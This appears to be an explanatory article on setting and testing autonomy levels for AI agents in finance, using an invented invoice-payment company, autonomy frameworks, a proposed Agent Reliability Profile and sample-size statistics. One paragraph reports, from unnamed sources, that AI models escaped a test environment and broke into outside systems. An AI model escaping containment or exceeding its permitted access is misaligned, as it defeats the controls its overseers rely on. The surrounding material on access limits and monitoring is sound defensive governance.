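# Pre-launch checks for autonomous AI finance processes and keeping autonomy assessments current

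## What does it mean to give an AI finance process an autonomy level?

An autonomy level is a limit on how far an AI process may act without a person. Finance departments have to set such limits because their AI systems can now pay a supplier, post an entry to the ledger, close a fraud alert or turn down a loan application, as well as calculate and report. The company must decide which of these actions the system may take alone, which need a person's approval, and which only people may take. An autonomy assessment is a recorded judgement, with its evidence, that a process may run at a stated level.

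Banks already use such systems. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, cite the US bank BNY, where 20,000 employees are building AI agents on an internal platform, and DBS in Singapore, whose agents draft corporate credit assessments for about 1,500 employees. Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), expects delegation to go further. Its *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) describes AI that will initiate transactions and carry out decisions within agreed parameters.

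A hypothetical company pays 2,000 supplier invoices a day, averaging $800 each, for a daily total of $1.6 million. A person or a system must complete four steps for each invoice: read it, match it to the purchase order and the record of goods received, resolve any exceptions (a price that differs, a short delivery, a missing order), and release the payment to the bank.

Software has long done parts of this by fixed rules. A rule-based bot compares an invoice's quantity and price with the order's and passes the invoice if they agree within, say, 2 percent. The same input always produces the same result. In *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026), COSO, the US body behind a widely used framework for internal control, contrasts this static logic with generative AI, which is probabilistic, can produce wrong answers that sound confident, and can change its behaviour when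 the data shift or the vendor issues an update. COSO advises treating generative AI output as a claim that needs validation.

An AI agent takes actions as well as generating output. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines it as a compound software system that includes one or more AI models, operates in an environment and acts within it. If an invoice bills 100 units but the warehouse has recorded 90, an agent can look up the contract, find the delivery note, write to the warehouse and propose to pay for 90, even though nobody wrote a rule for that sequence. At the invented company, a language model reads the invoices and pairs their lines with the order lines, a fixed rule compares quantities and prices, and an agent works on the exceptions.

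### The five levels

Every step of that process fits one of five levels. At *human only*, a person does the step without AI. At *assisted*, the AI provides information or drafts, and a person does the work. At *approval first*, the AI proposes an action, and nothing happens until a person approves it. At *override possible*, the AI acts, but a person can stop the action before its consequences become permanent. At *unattended*, the AI acts without human review.

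They correspond one to one to the levels for finance departments that the consultancy MGI Research set out in 2026 in *How Should Enterprises Think About Finance AI Safety and Governance?* Two of those levels have conditions. An unattended step needs validated accuracy, errors that are cheap to undo and some control over how far a failure can spread. A step with override needs an override window (the time a person has to notice, decide on and stop an action) that is shorter than the reversal window (the time during which the company can still undo the action cheaply). If the invented company queues its payments at noon and sends the file to the bank at five, the reversal window is five hours, so a clerk who reads the payment report the next morning is too late to override them.

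Feng and colleagues define autonomy levels for agents in general by what the user still does. An *operator* does the planning and calls on the agent for help. A *collaborator* shares the planning and the work with the agent. A *consultant* gives feedback and direction while the agent plans and executes. An *approver* steps in only when the agent meets an obstacle or needs sign-off for a consequential action. An *observer* can only read the logs and press an emergency stop.

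The Agent Reliability Profile, a proposed standard record of what a financial institution claims about an agent and on what evidence, includes a third scale. Hsu and colleagues circulated it as a working draft in September 2026. They adapted its tiers, T0 to T4, from engineering scales such as the one for automated driving, and each tier specifies who takes over when the agent cannot continue. Up to T2, a person either performs the task or approves every material action. At T3, the agent handles the whole task but asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. A person then takes over, and Hsu and colleagues locate the risk in that handoff. At T4, nobody approves actions as they happen. Software blocks actions outside the agreed limits, and if the system fails, it must fall back to a tested safe state on its own. Agents with unspecified limits or an unspecified fallback get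 the status U, for unprofiled. The draft classes this as a finding, and the institution must fix the gap, suspend the agent or formally accept it as high risk.

| Level | AI Autonomy framework (MGI) | Closest user role | Closest Profile tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | 1, not a fit for AI | none | none |
| Assisted | 2, AI-assisted | operator, in part collaborator | T0, T1 |
| Approval first | 3, human-in-the-loop | approver, if every action counts as consequential | T2 |
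| Override possible | 4, human-on-the-loop | consultant, in part | T3, in part |
| Unattended | 5, fully autonomous | observer | T4 |

The middle levels of different autonomy schemes don't match. Feng and colleagues place the approver role at level 4 of 5, while MGI places an agent that needs a signature for every payment at level 3. The same term can also have different meanings. Berchem's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* explains that the Mills Review took its spectrum from Feng and colleagues' essay. But in the wording quoted in Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*, "consultant" means that the AI recommends and the human decides, whereas in the essay the agent is already executing at that level. A buyer therefore learns very little from a vendor's claim that its product runs "at level 4" without knowing which scheme the vendor is using.

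At T3, a person steps in when the system prompts them, whereas *override possible* means a person can step in on their own initiative. The difference matters for payments because only an override protects against an error the system has not detected. A process can have both, but a company that has only T3 should not record it as an override.

All of these scales can also misdescribe what happens in practice. If the approval log shows that reviewers accept proposals by reflex, Hsu and colleagues classify a T2 deployment as T3, whatever its settings require. The autonomy a process has in practice is called its effective autonomy, and it exceeds the assigned level when people approve without checking. This could easily happen at the invoice company, where 2,000 approvals a day at 30 seconds each would take almost 17 hours, about the full working day of two clerks.

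A higher autonomy level does not always mean more risk, so the level has to be read together with what the process can do. Hsu and colleagues point out that a T4 system with a well-tested safe state may be safer than a T3 system whose human fallback is unreliable. Considering only the type of action, they also rank a fully autonomous agent with read-only access as less risky than a copilot that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval.

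### Capability and permission

These levels describe what the AI is allowed to do, not how good it is. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) base a governance scheme for their employer, ExxonMobil, on this distinction. They rate each system twice, once for what it can technically do (C1 to C5) and once for what the organisation allows it to do (A1 to A5). They compare this to employees, who may be able to do a task alone and still need approval first. Accounts departments already work this way, since even a clerk experienced enough to judge any invoice has a signing limit.

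Reviewers first assess what the system is capable of, which limits how much autonomy it can be permitted. They then decide whether the risk is acceptable, considering the possible impact, whether the actions are reversible, who is accountable and what would limit the damage. The lowest level the procedure can assign is A1, where the system acts only when a person calls on it. An application that is too risky even at A1 needs a redesign.

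Two deployed systems run with less autonomy than their capabilities would allow. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. It can plan and carry out a multi-step repair from a general request, so it is rated C4, but the company keeps it at A3, under supervision, because an uncontrolled repair job could corrupt downstream data systems. The other answers engineers' questions about oil wells, drawing on some 20,000 field reports a year. It is capable enough for A3 but runs at A2, as an adviser only, because nobody can check its conclusions against an independent answer and wrongly sized equipment cannot be corrected once it is down the well. Zheng and colleagues describe their own company's systems, and neither is in finance, so the cases illustrate the method but don't test whether it prevents losses.

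The cap is the weaker half of the scheme. Their table limits a simple pattern-recognition model to A1, although their text says a less capable system might get more freedom within a tight scope. The text is the better guide for finance, where companies can reasonably let a rule that compares two numbers run unattended even though it has almost no capability. Feng and colleagues also treat autonomy as a design decision that need not follow capability in either direction, and say an agent with modest capability can work alone on simple, well-defined tasks.

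What an AI agent is permitted to do also changes how much the company must be able to show afterwards. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) uses a shorter scale (assist, recommend, act with approval, act autonomously) and gives the example of a credit agent. If the agent summarises an applicant's file, a human reviewer still makes the lending decision, but if it may refuse the loan, the bank must later be able to reconstruct and explain the refusal, even if the model is the same.

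### Choosing a level

If capability does not settle a function's autonomy level, MGI Research offers nine questions for setting it. The answer to any of the first three can settle the level before anyone considers the rest. When there is doubt about which level fits, the most restrictive one applies.

Reversibility comes first. Under MGI's test, a company should treat an action as irreversible if undoing it takes a manual clean-up, a message to a customer, a financial adjustment or a conversation with the auditor, even if someone could in theory undo it. A wrong match is therefore reversible while the payment is still in the queue, but a payment to the wrong supplier is irreversible even if the supplier returns the money. Hsu and colleagues reach a similar result by looking at the type of action. They class a draft as fully reversible, a hold on a transaction as partially reversible and moving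 funds as irreversible.

The next question concerns money, and it has two parts: what one mistake costs, and what the same mistake costs when the system makes it again and again. MGI Research suggests full automation below $1,000 per transaction, a human override window from $1,000 to $25,000, and approval before execution above that. At $800, the average invoice would qualify for full automation. The repeated mistake looks different. MGI Research's *Five Ideas to Improve AI Deployments in Finance* multiplies three quantities to get the exposure:

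exposure = items per day × error rate × detection lag in days

The detection lag is the time between the start of a systematic error and its discovery. If a process pays 2,000 invoices a day, averaging $800 each, and gets 1 percent wrong, it makes 600 wrong payments worth $480,000 in 30 days. If someone notices within a day, it makes only 20, worth $16,000. The company may recover some of the money, so these are upper figures for an error of this size, but the thirtyfold difference comes entirely from the lag, which a limit per transaction doesn't account for.

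The dollar thresholds also deserve some caution because MGI Research, a consultancy, calls them sample starting points and has published no validation of them. They don't account for company size, though $25,000 is negligible for some businesses and a month's wages for others. MGI Research gives sounder advice when it says that a company should write its thresholds down, whatever they are, because a missing policy becomes a liability of its own after an incident.

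MGI's third question is whether someone is personally liable for the result. The answer here depends on a distinction between two kinds of internal control, the checks a company uses to keep errors out of its accounts.

An automated application control is a check that software carries out by itself, such as a rule that blocks an invoice when its price differs from the order. The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing such controls, notes that entirely automated ones are generally not subject to breakdowns from human failure. An auditor may therefore rely on earlier tests after confirming that the program has not changed and that the controls over access and program changes still work. The control may also depend on the data and parameters it uses, as an interest calculation depends on a correct table of rates.

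A management review control depends on a person's judgement. Fogarty, Beasley and Prawitt (2020), in *Perspectives on Management Review Controls*, define it as a review of aggregated financial information or estimates by knowledgeable people to detect misstatements at an appropriate level of precision. Comparing actual spending with the budget is a common example. In the invoice company, the controller's monthly review of total supplier costs would be such a control. A clerk's approval of one disputed invoice would not, because it concerns a single transaction. Fogarty and colleagues add that reviewers' biases and the pressures on them weaken these reviews, such as when an earnings target leads someone to discount bad news.

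According to MGI Research, AI may drive automated controls, with suitable logging, but management review controls need at least human approval, because a named person must own the conclusion and an AI cannot attest to it on that person's behalf. It also says some functions should stay human-only permanently. The rule does not clearly cover a language model that pairs invoice lines with order lines, because MGI Research describes automated controls as deterministic and rule-based, and the model is neither. An auditor's reason for trusting an unchanged program does not apply to the model without further evidence. The invented company therefore has good reason to compare prices and quantities with a fixed rule and use the model upstream of it.

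Precision is the fourth question, and it needs a separate answer for each kind of error. If the process holds back a correct invoice, the supplier is paid late and complains. If it passes a false one, the company loses the money. A company might tolerate 3 percent of the first error and almost none of the second, and an overall accuracy figure would hide the difference. Where tolerance is close to zero for both, MGI Research recommends that rule-based automation make the decision and AI only look for exceptions. Measuring precision also requires a ground truth, an independently established correct answer. A contract's start date has one, but as MGI Research observes, experienced accountants can disagree about whether two deliverables in a software contract are separate revenue obligations. A high confidence score on such a question does not show that the answer is correct.

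### One step, one deployment

These answers differ from step to step, so a single level for "invoice processing" would be wrong for some steps. MGI Research calls assigning one level to a whole workflow the most common governance error. In its example of billing reconciliation, matching invoices to standard contracts might safely run without approval, while corrections to customer accounts should wait for it. A single level would be too cautious for some parts of that workflow and too permissive for others. A reasonable assignment for the invented company looks like this.

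| Step | Level | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice | Unattended | Staff can correct a misread field cheaply before payment, and the next step exposes many misreadings |
| Match it to order and receipt | Unattended | A fixed rule checks price and quantity, and a wrong match is reversible until payment |
| Resolve exceptions | Approval first | The cases call for judgement, and the agent's proposals change what the company pays |
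| Release payment | Override possible up to $25,000, approval first above | A queued payment is easy to stop and a sent one hard to recover |

The assignment includes two limits. The model may read the bank account on an invoice but may not change the account on file, so an invoice with new bank details always becomes an exception. The $1,000 threshold alone would let most payments go out unattended, but the answer on reversibility applies instead because it is stricter.

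Splitting the work also creates a problem. If the system reads and matches an invoice without flagging anything, the invoice reaches the payment queue without anyone having seen it. A misreading that the match doesn't catch looks like any other clean invoice, so the override before release is the only human check on these invoices. Hsu and colleagues describe the same problem among cooperating agents, where one retrieves data, another constructs a transaction and a third submits it, and together they do something that none of them could do alone. They want the whole chain tested, and Zheng and colleagues likewise rate the capability of the composed system. The company needs to set a level for each step and then assess how much autonomy the steps have together.

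An autonomy level applies to a deployment, not a product. A deployment is one configured system in use, including its model version, instructions, tools, access rights, data, limits and accountable owner. Hsu and colleagues treat an agent with read-only access in a test environment as a different risk from the same product with live credentials. If a second company bought the invoice software, let it edit supplier records and set no cap on payments, that company would learn almost nothing about its own risk from the first company's assessment. Vendor tests can contribute evidence, but they cannot determine the level.

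Each row of the table is still a proposal. Before launch, the company has to check whether the evidence justifies the level it has assigned. After launch, it has to keep checking, because the vendor will replace the model, suppliers will change their invoices, and the daily volume may grow from 2,000 to 5,000.

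## What must be settled and checked before testing begins?

Suppose a vendor tells the invented company that its software reads invoices with 99 percent accuracy. The figure could refer to single fields or to whole invoices. If an invoice has ten fields, and the software gets each one right 99 percent of the time independently of the others, only about 90 percent of invoices will be free of errors. The company also doesn't know which invoices the vendor used. Test results can confirm or refute a claim about the process only once someone has written down what the process should do, under which conditions, and how many errors are acceptable.

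MLCommons' *Response to the FSB Consultation Report* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI agents. MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that runs AI benchmarks, was writing to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally. MLCommons argues that assurance must refer to a defined context, defined permitted and prohibited actions, and the institution's own controls, and that a general claim that a system is "safe" is not enough.

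A written claim also makes it harder for permissions to widen unnoticed, because each relaxation is a visible departure from what somebody approved. The Responsible AI Institute's *Agentic AI Governance Lessons from Financial Services* reports that payment agents began as decision-support tools that waited for a person to act. Their owners then relaxed the confirmation requirements because the systems had been reliable. The institute bases this on conversations with banks and payment networks and gives no figures, but the pattern is easy to believe.

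### The four parts of a claim

The Agent Reliability Profile is built around a claim of this kind. For a deployment D, Hsu and colleagues define its scope as

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

T is the autonomy tier, from T0 to T4. O is the operational design domain, the setting in which the agent should work, including its data, customers, jurisdiction and the cost of a failure. A⁺ and A⁻ are the permitted and prohibited actions. C is the control envelope, the safeguards around the agent.

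The draft lists 52 candidate domains, from mortgage origination to margin calls. Paying a company's own suppliers is not among them, but the list is open, so the invented company can add its own entry. For the envelope, the draft offers 55 controls, sorted by whether they sit in the model, its tools, the software that runs approvals and logs, or the wider computing environment, with further layers for cooperating agents and shared platforms. The position matters because an instruction never to edit supplier records works only if the model follows it, while a login without editing rights prevents the edits even if the model attempts them.

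Actions fall into twelve classes, graded mainly by how hard they are to undo. The examples here come from the invoice company.

| Class | Example | Reversibility in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Read | Open a supplier's record | Not applicable |
| A2 Analyse | Search the queue for duplicates | Not applicable |
| A3 Draft for a person | Draft a note on a held payment | Full |
| A4 Recommend or route | Refer a $40,000 payment to the treasurer | Full |
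| A5 Write internally | Add a comment to an invoice | Reversible |
| A6 Commit internally | Close a disputed invoice | Partial |
| A7 Communicate externally | Email a supplier | Hard to reverse |
| A8 Transact within bounds | Hold a queued payment | Partial |
| A9 Move funds | Send a payment to the bank | Irreversible |
| A10 File with a regulator | Submit a tax return | Irreversible, with legal effect |
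| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Raise its own payment limit | Irreversible, adds risk |
| A12 Delegate | Give another agent its bank login | Amplifies other risks |

The grading can understate the risk of actions that affect payments. Hsu and colleagues put updates to customer records in A5 because they are reversible, and a change to a supplier's bank account looks like the same kind of action. But if the agent enters the wrong account and a payment goes out a few hours later, the money goes to the wrong place, even though the record is easy to correct. The prohibited list therefore has to name specific operations as well as classes of action.

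The full Profile adds four elements to the scope:

P(D) = {S(D), E, F, V, I}

E stands for the evidence, F for the floors, V for the rules on when the claim lapses, and I for the identity of the issuer, the subject and the method, together with the signatures.

A floor is a pass-or-fail condition, and failing one blocks launch however good the average result is. The company should set the floors before the first run, or it will be tempted to fit them to the results. Assessors check them before they calculate any graded score. In the draft's examples, even attempting certain prohibited actions breaches a floor. If the invoice agent tries to pay an unknown account, it fails even if the bank's software blocks the payment.

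The Profile also records where the evidence for each entry came from. An entry can be measured, checked against the running configuration, taken from a signed document, attested by a named owner, or absent. For example, if the $25,000 limit on payments without prior approval appears only in the treasury policy, its source is a document. If someone has looked up the setting in the bank's portal, the source is the configuration. The limit counts as measured once a tester has submitted a payment of $25,001 and seen the system block it.

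### A claim for payment release

Filled in for the last step of the invoice process, the claim could look like this. The caps and the error rate are illustrative.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Deployment | Payment-release agent with the model version, instructions, tools and logins in the dated inventory; owner: head of accounts payable |
| Autonomy | Override possible (T3): the agent releases payments up to $25,000 and hands doubtful ones to a clerk |
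| Domain | One US company, approved domestic suppliers, dollar invoices that passed the match or that a person cleared; at most 2,500 payments and $2 million a day |
| Permitted | Read invoices and supplier records, search for duplicates, add comments, hold payments, refer payments to a person, send queued payments up to $25,000 |
| Prohibited | Send larger payments, pay an account not on file, create or edit supplier records, contact suppliers, file with authorities, change limits or access, delegate to other agents |
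| Controls | Queue closes at noon; a clerk can stop any payment until five; the bank enforces the value limits; the login cannot edit supplier records; logs sit outside the agent's reach; a clerk can shut the agent down |
| Floors | No attempt at a prohibited action, no payment sent after a clerk has stopped it, no payment missing from the log |
| Graded result | At most 0.5 percent of payments go to the wrong supplier, have the wrong amount or repeat an earlier payment |
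| Outside the claim | Foreign currency, advance payments, refunds, payroll, suppliers added that day |
| Validity | Until a stated date or a material change, whichever comes first |

The treasurer personally releases any payment above $25,000, so the agent only refers those payments to the treasurer. The clerk's override appears under controls because the Profile's tiers have no separate place for it.

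Writing the claim out exposes a problem, because one clerk has five hours to look at 2,000 payments, or nine seconds each. If the clerk only scrolls through the list, the effective autonomy is unattended and the autonomy entry is false. The company could assign more clerks, or have them focus on large and unusual payments and acknowledge that the rest go out unattended. A trial can then show whether the clerks catch errors.

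### How strong the evidence is

The Profile has three assurance levels. At Level 1, the company compiles the claim from its own documents and settings, runs nothing, and has a named owner sign it. At Level 2, the company tests the agent in its own environment. At Level 3, a qualified independent assessor runs the tests and signs the result. Each of the four axes (autonomy, domain, actions and controls) gets its own level, and the weakest sets the headline:

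L(headline) = min(L_T, L_O, L_A, L_C)

Suppose an outside assessor has verified the invoice agent's permitted actions and controls, the company has tested the domain itself, and the only evidence for the autonomy tier is a procedure manual. The levels are 3, 3, 2 and 1, so the headline is the lowest, Level 1. This rule prevents a company from advertising an audited access system when nobody has checked whether its clerks pay attention. But the headline would also be Level 1 if nobody had tested anything, so Hsu and colleagues show all four levels beside it.

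Autonomy will often be the last axis to rise, because the evidence for it comes from the approval log and a new process doesn't have one yet. The levels rate the evidence about an agent rather than the agent itself, so an independently tested agent can still be a poor one. Results from a shared benchmark get a separate flag because they allow comparison between institutions but don't add assurance about how the agent behaves in production.

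Companies that build many agents on one platform can make an additional claim about the platform, for example that no agent on it can exceed T2 or reach another department's data. Each agent's Profile then refers to that claim. This saves work, but if the claim is false, every Profile that depends on it is invalid too.

Nobody appears to have published a Profile of a real deployment or a criticism of the working draft. Hsu and colleagues plan first to test whether two institutions would describe the same deployment in the same words, so even the vocabulary is unproven. Their three worked examples are a coding agent, an agent that sorts financial-crime alerts and one that handles payment exceptions. All three run at T2 and none may move money, so the payment-release claim above goes further than any of them. Two of the examples also set a "mandatory threshold" for how often the agent must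 recognise that it has left its domain, but they don't give a number.

The lead author, Hsu, also has interests in the field. His speaker biography for OSFF London, a conference on open-source software in finance, lists him as co-chair of the MLCommons group behind the proposal and as a policy adviser to Stripe and Anthropic. The draft uses Stripe's agents as examples, and Anthropic sells models that agents run on. The proposal also competes with TrustX for Finance, which the Responsible AI Institute (2026) launched in June and which classifies systems by autonomy, authority, reach and persistence. A company can borrow the Profile's structure today, because writing down a scope and its exclusions is useful under any scheme, but it should not expect a bank or an auditor to recognise the result.

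### Checks that need no test run

Some parts of the claim can be found to be false before the agent processes any invoices. The entry for actions is false if the agent's login permits a prohibited action, and the entry for controls is false if a documented safeguard is missing from the running system. Checking both only requires comparing the documents with the settings.

MGI Research has announced a research note on pre-launch checks but does not appear to have published it. The checks below follow partly from the Profile and partly from ordinary accounts payable practice.

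The first step is to inventory every part of the deployment, since every other check refers to this record. Hsu and colleagues would also include the hosting and the date on which this configuration was in force. There is also reason to record the order in which agents work and the information each one receives, which Han calls a hidden layer of policy because changing it can change financial actions while the model stays the same. At the invoice company, an exceptions agent that sees the supplier's payment history may propose something different from one that sees only the disputed invoice. Companies with many old systems may struggle to list every tool an agent can reach. Hsu and colleagues would closely scrutinize a deployment without a complete list, whatever its claimed tier.

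Next, someone should export the agent's actual permissions from the accounting system and the bank's portal and compare them with the documented ones. In the typical conflict, the policy grants read-only access but the login can write. This easily happens when an administrator sets up the agent by copying a clerk's account, including every right the clerk has collected over the years. The most dangerous combination is a login that can both edit bank details and release payments, which companies have long avoided giving to any one employee.

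Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* reports that several banks restricted their agents' logins and system access after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into outside systems. The banks are also keeping passwords and activity records where the agents cannot reach them. The report relies on unnamed sources, and no bank had suffered such an incident.

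The supplier master file, the central list of suppliers with their bank details and payment terms, needs a separate check for duplicate suppliers. If "Miller Tools" and "Miller Tools Inc." are the same firm under two supplier numbers, a duplicate check that compares supplier and invoice numbers will let the same invoice through twice. Testing may not reveal the error, because a tester who uses the master file as ground truth will score both payments as correct. A search for shared tax numbers, shared bank accounts and similar names will find many such pairs before any AI is involved.

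Data lineage, the path of each figure from its source to the payment file, can hide a similar fault. If the model cannot read a price on an invoice and the software fills the gap with the price from the purchase order, the fixed rule compares the order with itself and the invoice always passes. MGI Research reports that many organisations find their data infrastructure a bigger bottleneck than model quality. It gives no figures, but a better model would change little in either case.

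The owner must be a named person with the authority to stop payments and refuse a change. Under the Profile, that person resolves or accepts every conflict between documents and settings before signing. The head of accounts payable fits the role better than the IT manager who installed the software, because the IT manager can switch the agent off but cannot judge whether a payment was right.

The written value limits must match the ones set in the software. A limit per payment is not enough, because five $20,000 payments to one supplier would each fall under a $25,000 limit. The Profile's catalogue includes caps on value, volume and speed. The invoice company already has limits per payment and per day, and it could add a cap of $50,000 per supplier per day.

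The last item to settle is the contract with the software supplier. Han points out that providers change hosted models on their own schedule, and that fixing the model's version does not preserve the whole environment it ran in. The company should therefore ask for advance notice of changes to the model, the supplier's own instructions and the hosting, and for time to test a new version while the old one still runs. Otherwise, the inventory can become wrong without anyone at the company knowing.

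Buyers currently have to negotiate this information one contract at a time. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, BPI urge adoption of voluntary guidance for agentic AI use* (2026) reports that two US bank associations asked a centre within NIST, the federal standards agency, for a "nutrition label". The label would give standard baseline information for due diligence, with more detail where the risk is higher.

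### How much could go wrong before anyone notices?

The claim allows 0.5 percent of payments to be wrong. Whether the company can live with that depends on its exposure. With 2,000 invoices a day and a detection lag of 30 days, the formula gives

2,000 × 0.005 × 30 = 300 wrong payments

At $800 each, the full value of the wrong payments is $240,000. If each error were an overpayment of 10 percent, the excess would be only $24,000.

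The lag must be counted in the same type of day as the payment volume. If the company pays only on weekdays, 30 calendar days contain about 21 payment days, and the result falls to roughly 210 payments. MGI Research's example is imprecise about the lag. It compares 9,000 affected records after 90 days with 100 when someone catches the error "in real time", but 100 records is a full day's worth of errors.

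The formula also assumes a constant error rate. If the rate instead climbs steadily from zero to 1 percent over the 30 days, the total is still about 300 errors, but more than half of them fall in the last ten days. Discovery after 15 days would then leave 75 wrong payments, compared with 150 at a constant rate, so early detection is worth more when an error is growing. Exposure also increases with volume, rising to $600,000 at 5,000 invoices a day and the same error rate.

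Multiplying by $800 assumes that errors are equally likely on large and small invoices. Suppose 95 percent of invoices average $400 and the other 5 percent average $8,400, for an overall average of $800. If the model makes errors only on long invoices, and those are the large ones, 300 errors involve $2.52 million, compared with $120,000 if it makes them only on the small ones. The company should calculate exposure separately by invoice size and by type of error, because the lag before an error is noticed also varies by type. Suppliers will usually complain about an underpayment but have less reason to report an overpayment.

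The assumption of independent errors is the most misleading one. It doesn't change the average, but it makes the monthly total look more predictable than it is likely to be. If each payment had its own separate 0.5 percent chance of being wrong, the total over 30 days would nearly always lie between about 265 and 335. An AI process is unlikely to produce such steady totals, because the same model handles every invoice and one change in a big supplier's layout can cause the same mistake hundreds of times. If nothing went wrong in nine months out of ten, and a fault affected 5 percent of payments in the tenth, the average would still be 0.5 percent, but the bad month would bring 3,000 wrong payments worth $2.4 million.

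A company can also start from the gross exposure it will accept and work out which controls it needs. If the limit is $50,000, a steady error rate of 0.5 percent costs $8,000 a day and leaves the company six days to notice. The fault that affects 5 percent of payments costs $80,000 a day and exceeds the limit on the first afternoon. A weekly review is too slow for either. For the larger fault, the company needs a check that can hold the whole queue before five o'clock, for instance when an unusual share of one supplier's invoices differs from that supplier's past pattern.

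## How many test cases show that the error rate is low enough?

The payment-release claim allows at most 0.5 percent of payments to be wrong. The invented company can test it by running invoices with known correct answers through the process and counting the errors. Finding no errors in 100 invoices would not be enough, because a process that gets 1 percent of payments wrong, twice the limit, has a 37 percent chance of the same result.

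If p is the true error rate and errors are independent, each case comes out right with probability 1 − p, and n cases in a row come out right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The company wants a test that a process at the limit would rarely pass by luck. Statisticians usually take "rarely" to mean one time in twenty, so they set

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

and solve for n, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so n is close to 3/p. Turned around, n cases without an error show, at 95 percent confidence, that the error rate is below about 3/n.

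The 100 clean invoices therefore only show that the error rate is below 3 percent, which would still allow 60 wrong payments a day. Showing that it is below 0.5 percent takes 598 clean cases, and showing that it is below 0.1 percent takes 2,995. The 95 percent is the probability that a process exactly at the limit would fail the test, not the probability that this process is below the limit.

An error does not have to end the test, but it raises the number of cases.

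| Errors found | Cases for a 0.5% limit | Cases for a 0.1% limit | Chance that a process with a true rate of 0.1% passes the 0.5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 598 | 2,995 | 55% |
| At most one | about 950 | about 4,740 | 75% |
| At most two | about 1,260 | about 6,290 | 87% |

The last column shows that a process with a fifth of the permitted error rate would still fail the smallest test almost half the time, because that test allows no errors. With 1,260 cases and two errors allowed, the same process usually passes, while a process at the permitted limit passes only one time in twenty.

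The company has to choose its row before it sees any results. If it starts with 598 cases and extends the test to 950 after finding one error, a process with an error rate at the limit has an almost 8 percent chance of passing, instead of 5 percent. Starting over with a fresh sample after each failure raises that chance further, to 40 percent after ten attempts. Hsu and colleagues also want the test plan to set the number of runs.

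Finding enough invoices is easy, since 598 is less than a third of a day's volume, but establishing the correct answer for each one takes time. If an accountant needs ten minutes per invoice to work out from the original documents what the company should have paid, 598 invoices take about 100 hours and 2,995 take about 500. A company should therefore not set a tighter limit on the error rate than its exposure requires.

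No number of passed test cases can show that an error never happens. After 598 runs without an attempt to pay an unknown account, the process could still attempt up to ten such payments a day. A requirement that something must never happen therefore needs a technical block as well as a test with no failures.

### Which invoices belong in the test

The formula treats every case as a separate random draw from the invoices that the process will handle. Suppose the 598 invoices instead come from only 20 suppliers, about 30 from each. If the model reads one invoice from a supplier correctly, it will probably read the next one correctly too, because the layout is the same. Survey statisticians correct for this with

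effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of cases per supplier and ρ measures how similar the results for one supplier are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With ρ at 0.2, the 598 invoices are worth about 88, and a clean test shows only that the error rate is below 3.4 percent. With ρ at 1, they are worth 20, and the bound is 14 percent. A random draw from all of the month's invoices avoids the problem for the suppliers the company has now, but not for a supplier whose layout the model has never seen.

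Project teams tend to collect invoices that are easy to get, such as recent ones with clean scans and no dispute. Public benchmarks can have the same weakness. *FinBalance* (2026), a test of reconciling accounts across several documents, supplies clean text, so a model's score leaves out the errors it would make reading a bad scan. A sample from one quiet week would also miss year-end corrections.

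If the team adjusts its instructions until the agent handles all 598 test invoices correctly, the result shows only that the team has fixed those 598, and the bound of 3/n no longer holds. The company should set aside invoices for the final test that nobody on the project sees beforehand, and replace them once the team has seen them. If the invoices are old, the tester also has to restore the accounting records to the day each one arrived. Otherwise, an agent with access to the accounting system can look up the payment that a clerk made.

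A random sample can include too few large invoices to show that the process handles them reliably, even when they account for most of the money. In the earlier example, 5 percent of invoices average $8,400 and the rest average $400. A random sample of 598 contains about 30 of the large ones. Even if the process gets all 30 right, its error rate on large invoices could still be almost 10 percent. The company receives 100 large invoices a day, so that error rate would mean nearly ten wrong payments a day, worth about $80,000 in total.

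Stratified sampling solves this by dividing the invoices into groups and testing each group separately. With 598 clean cases for large invoices and 598 for small ones, the company has the same bound on both. It pays for this with twice as many cases, and it has to weight the groups by their real shares when it estimates the overall error rate:

overall rate = 0.95 × rate on small invoices + 0.05 × rate on large invoices

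Each additional group, such as credit notes or new suppliers, requires more test cases, so only groups in which errors are likely or expensive warrant a full sample of their own.

Alternatively, the company can sample dollars instead of invoices, as auditors often do. It draws 598 dollars at random from a month's payments and checks the invoice to which each dollar belongs. An $8,400 invoice is then 21 times as likely to be sampled as a $400 one, and about 314 of the 598 draws land on large invoices. If none of the sampled invoices is wrong, the company can conclude that at most 0.5 percent of the money it pays out, or $8,000 a day, goes into wrong payments. This method can miss underpayments. If the model misreads $8,400 as $84 and the company samples from the amounts the model proposed, the invoice is only a hundredth as likely to be selected as it should be, so the company needs to check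 small amounts separately.

Some situations are too rare to turn up in a random sample, so the tester has to build them. Hsu and colleagues propose including tasks near and beyond the edge of the agent's scope, contradictory instructions and outdated data, and recording what the tests did not cover. These cases help find faults, but they should not count toward the 598 because they do not reflect the daily mix of tasks.

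### Paying a bad invoice and holding a good one

Suppose 2 percent of incoming invoices are faulty, for example because they are duplicates or have the wrong price. Software that approved every invoice would be right 98 percent of the time, even though it caught none of the faulty ones. The company therefore needs one test for false approvals and another for false rejections.

A random sample of 598 contains only about 12 faulty invoices. Even if the process catches all 12, it could still miss 22 percent of faulty invoices in general, or about nine of the 40 that arrive each day. The company should therefore collect faulty invoices from past years, create more, and test them separately. Ordinary invoices are enough to test for false rejections. If the company tolerates false rejections of 3 percent of correct invoices, testing 99 correct invoices without a false rejection would establish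 that limit, although at that rate clerks would have to clear about 60 good invoices a day. The company must measure the rates of missed faulty invoices and false rejections with the same settings, because a process can always approve fewer bad invoices by holding more good ones.

Because errors also differ in cost, the tester should record the amount at stake in each case and how much of it the company could recover.

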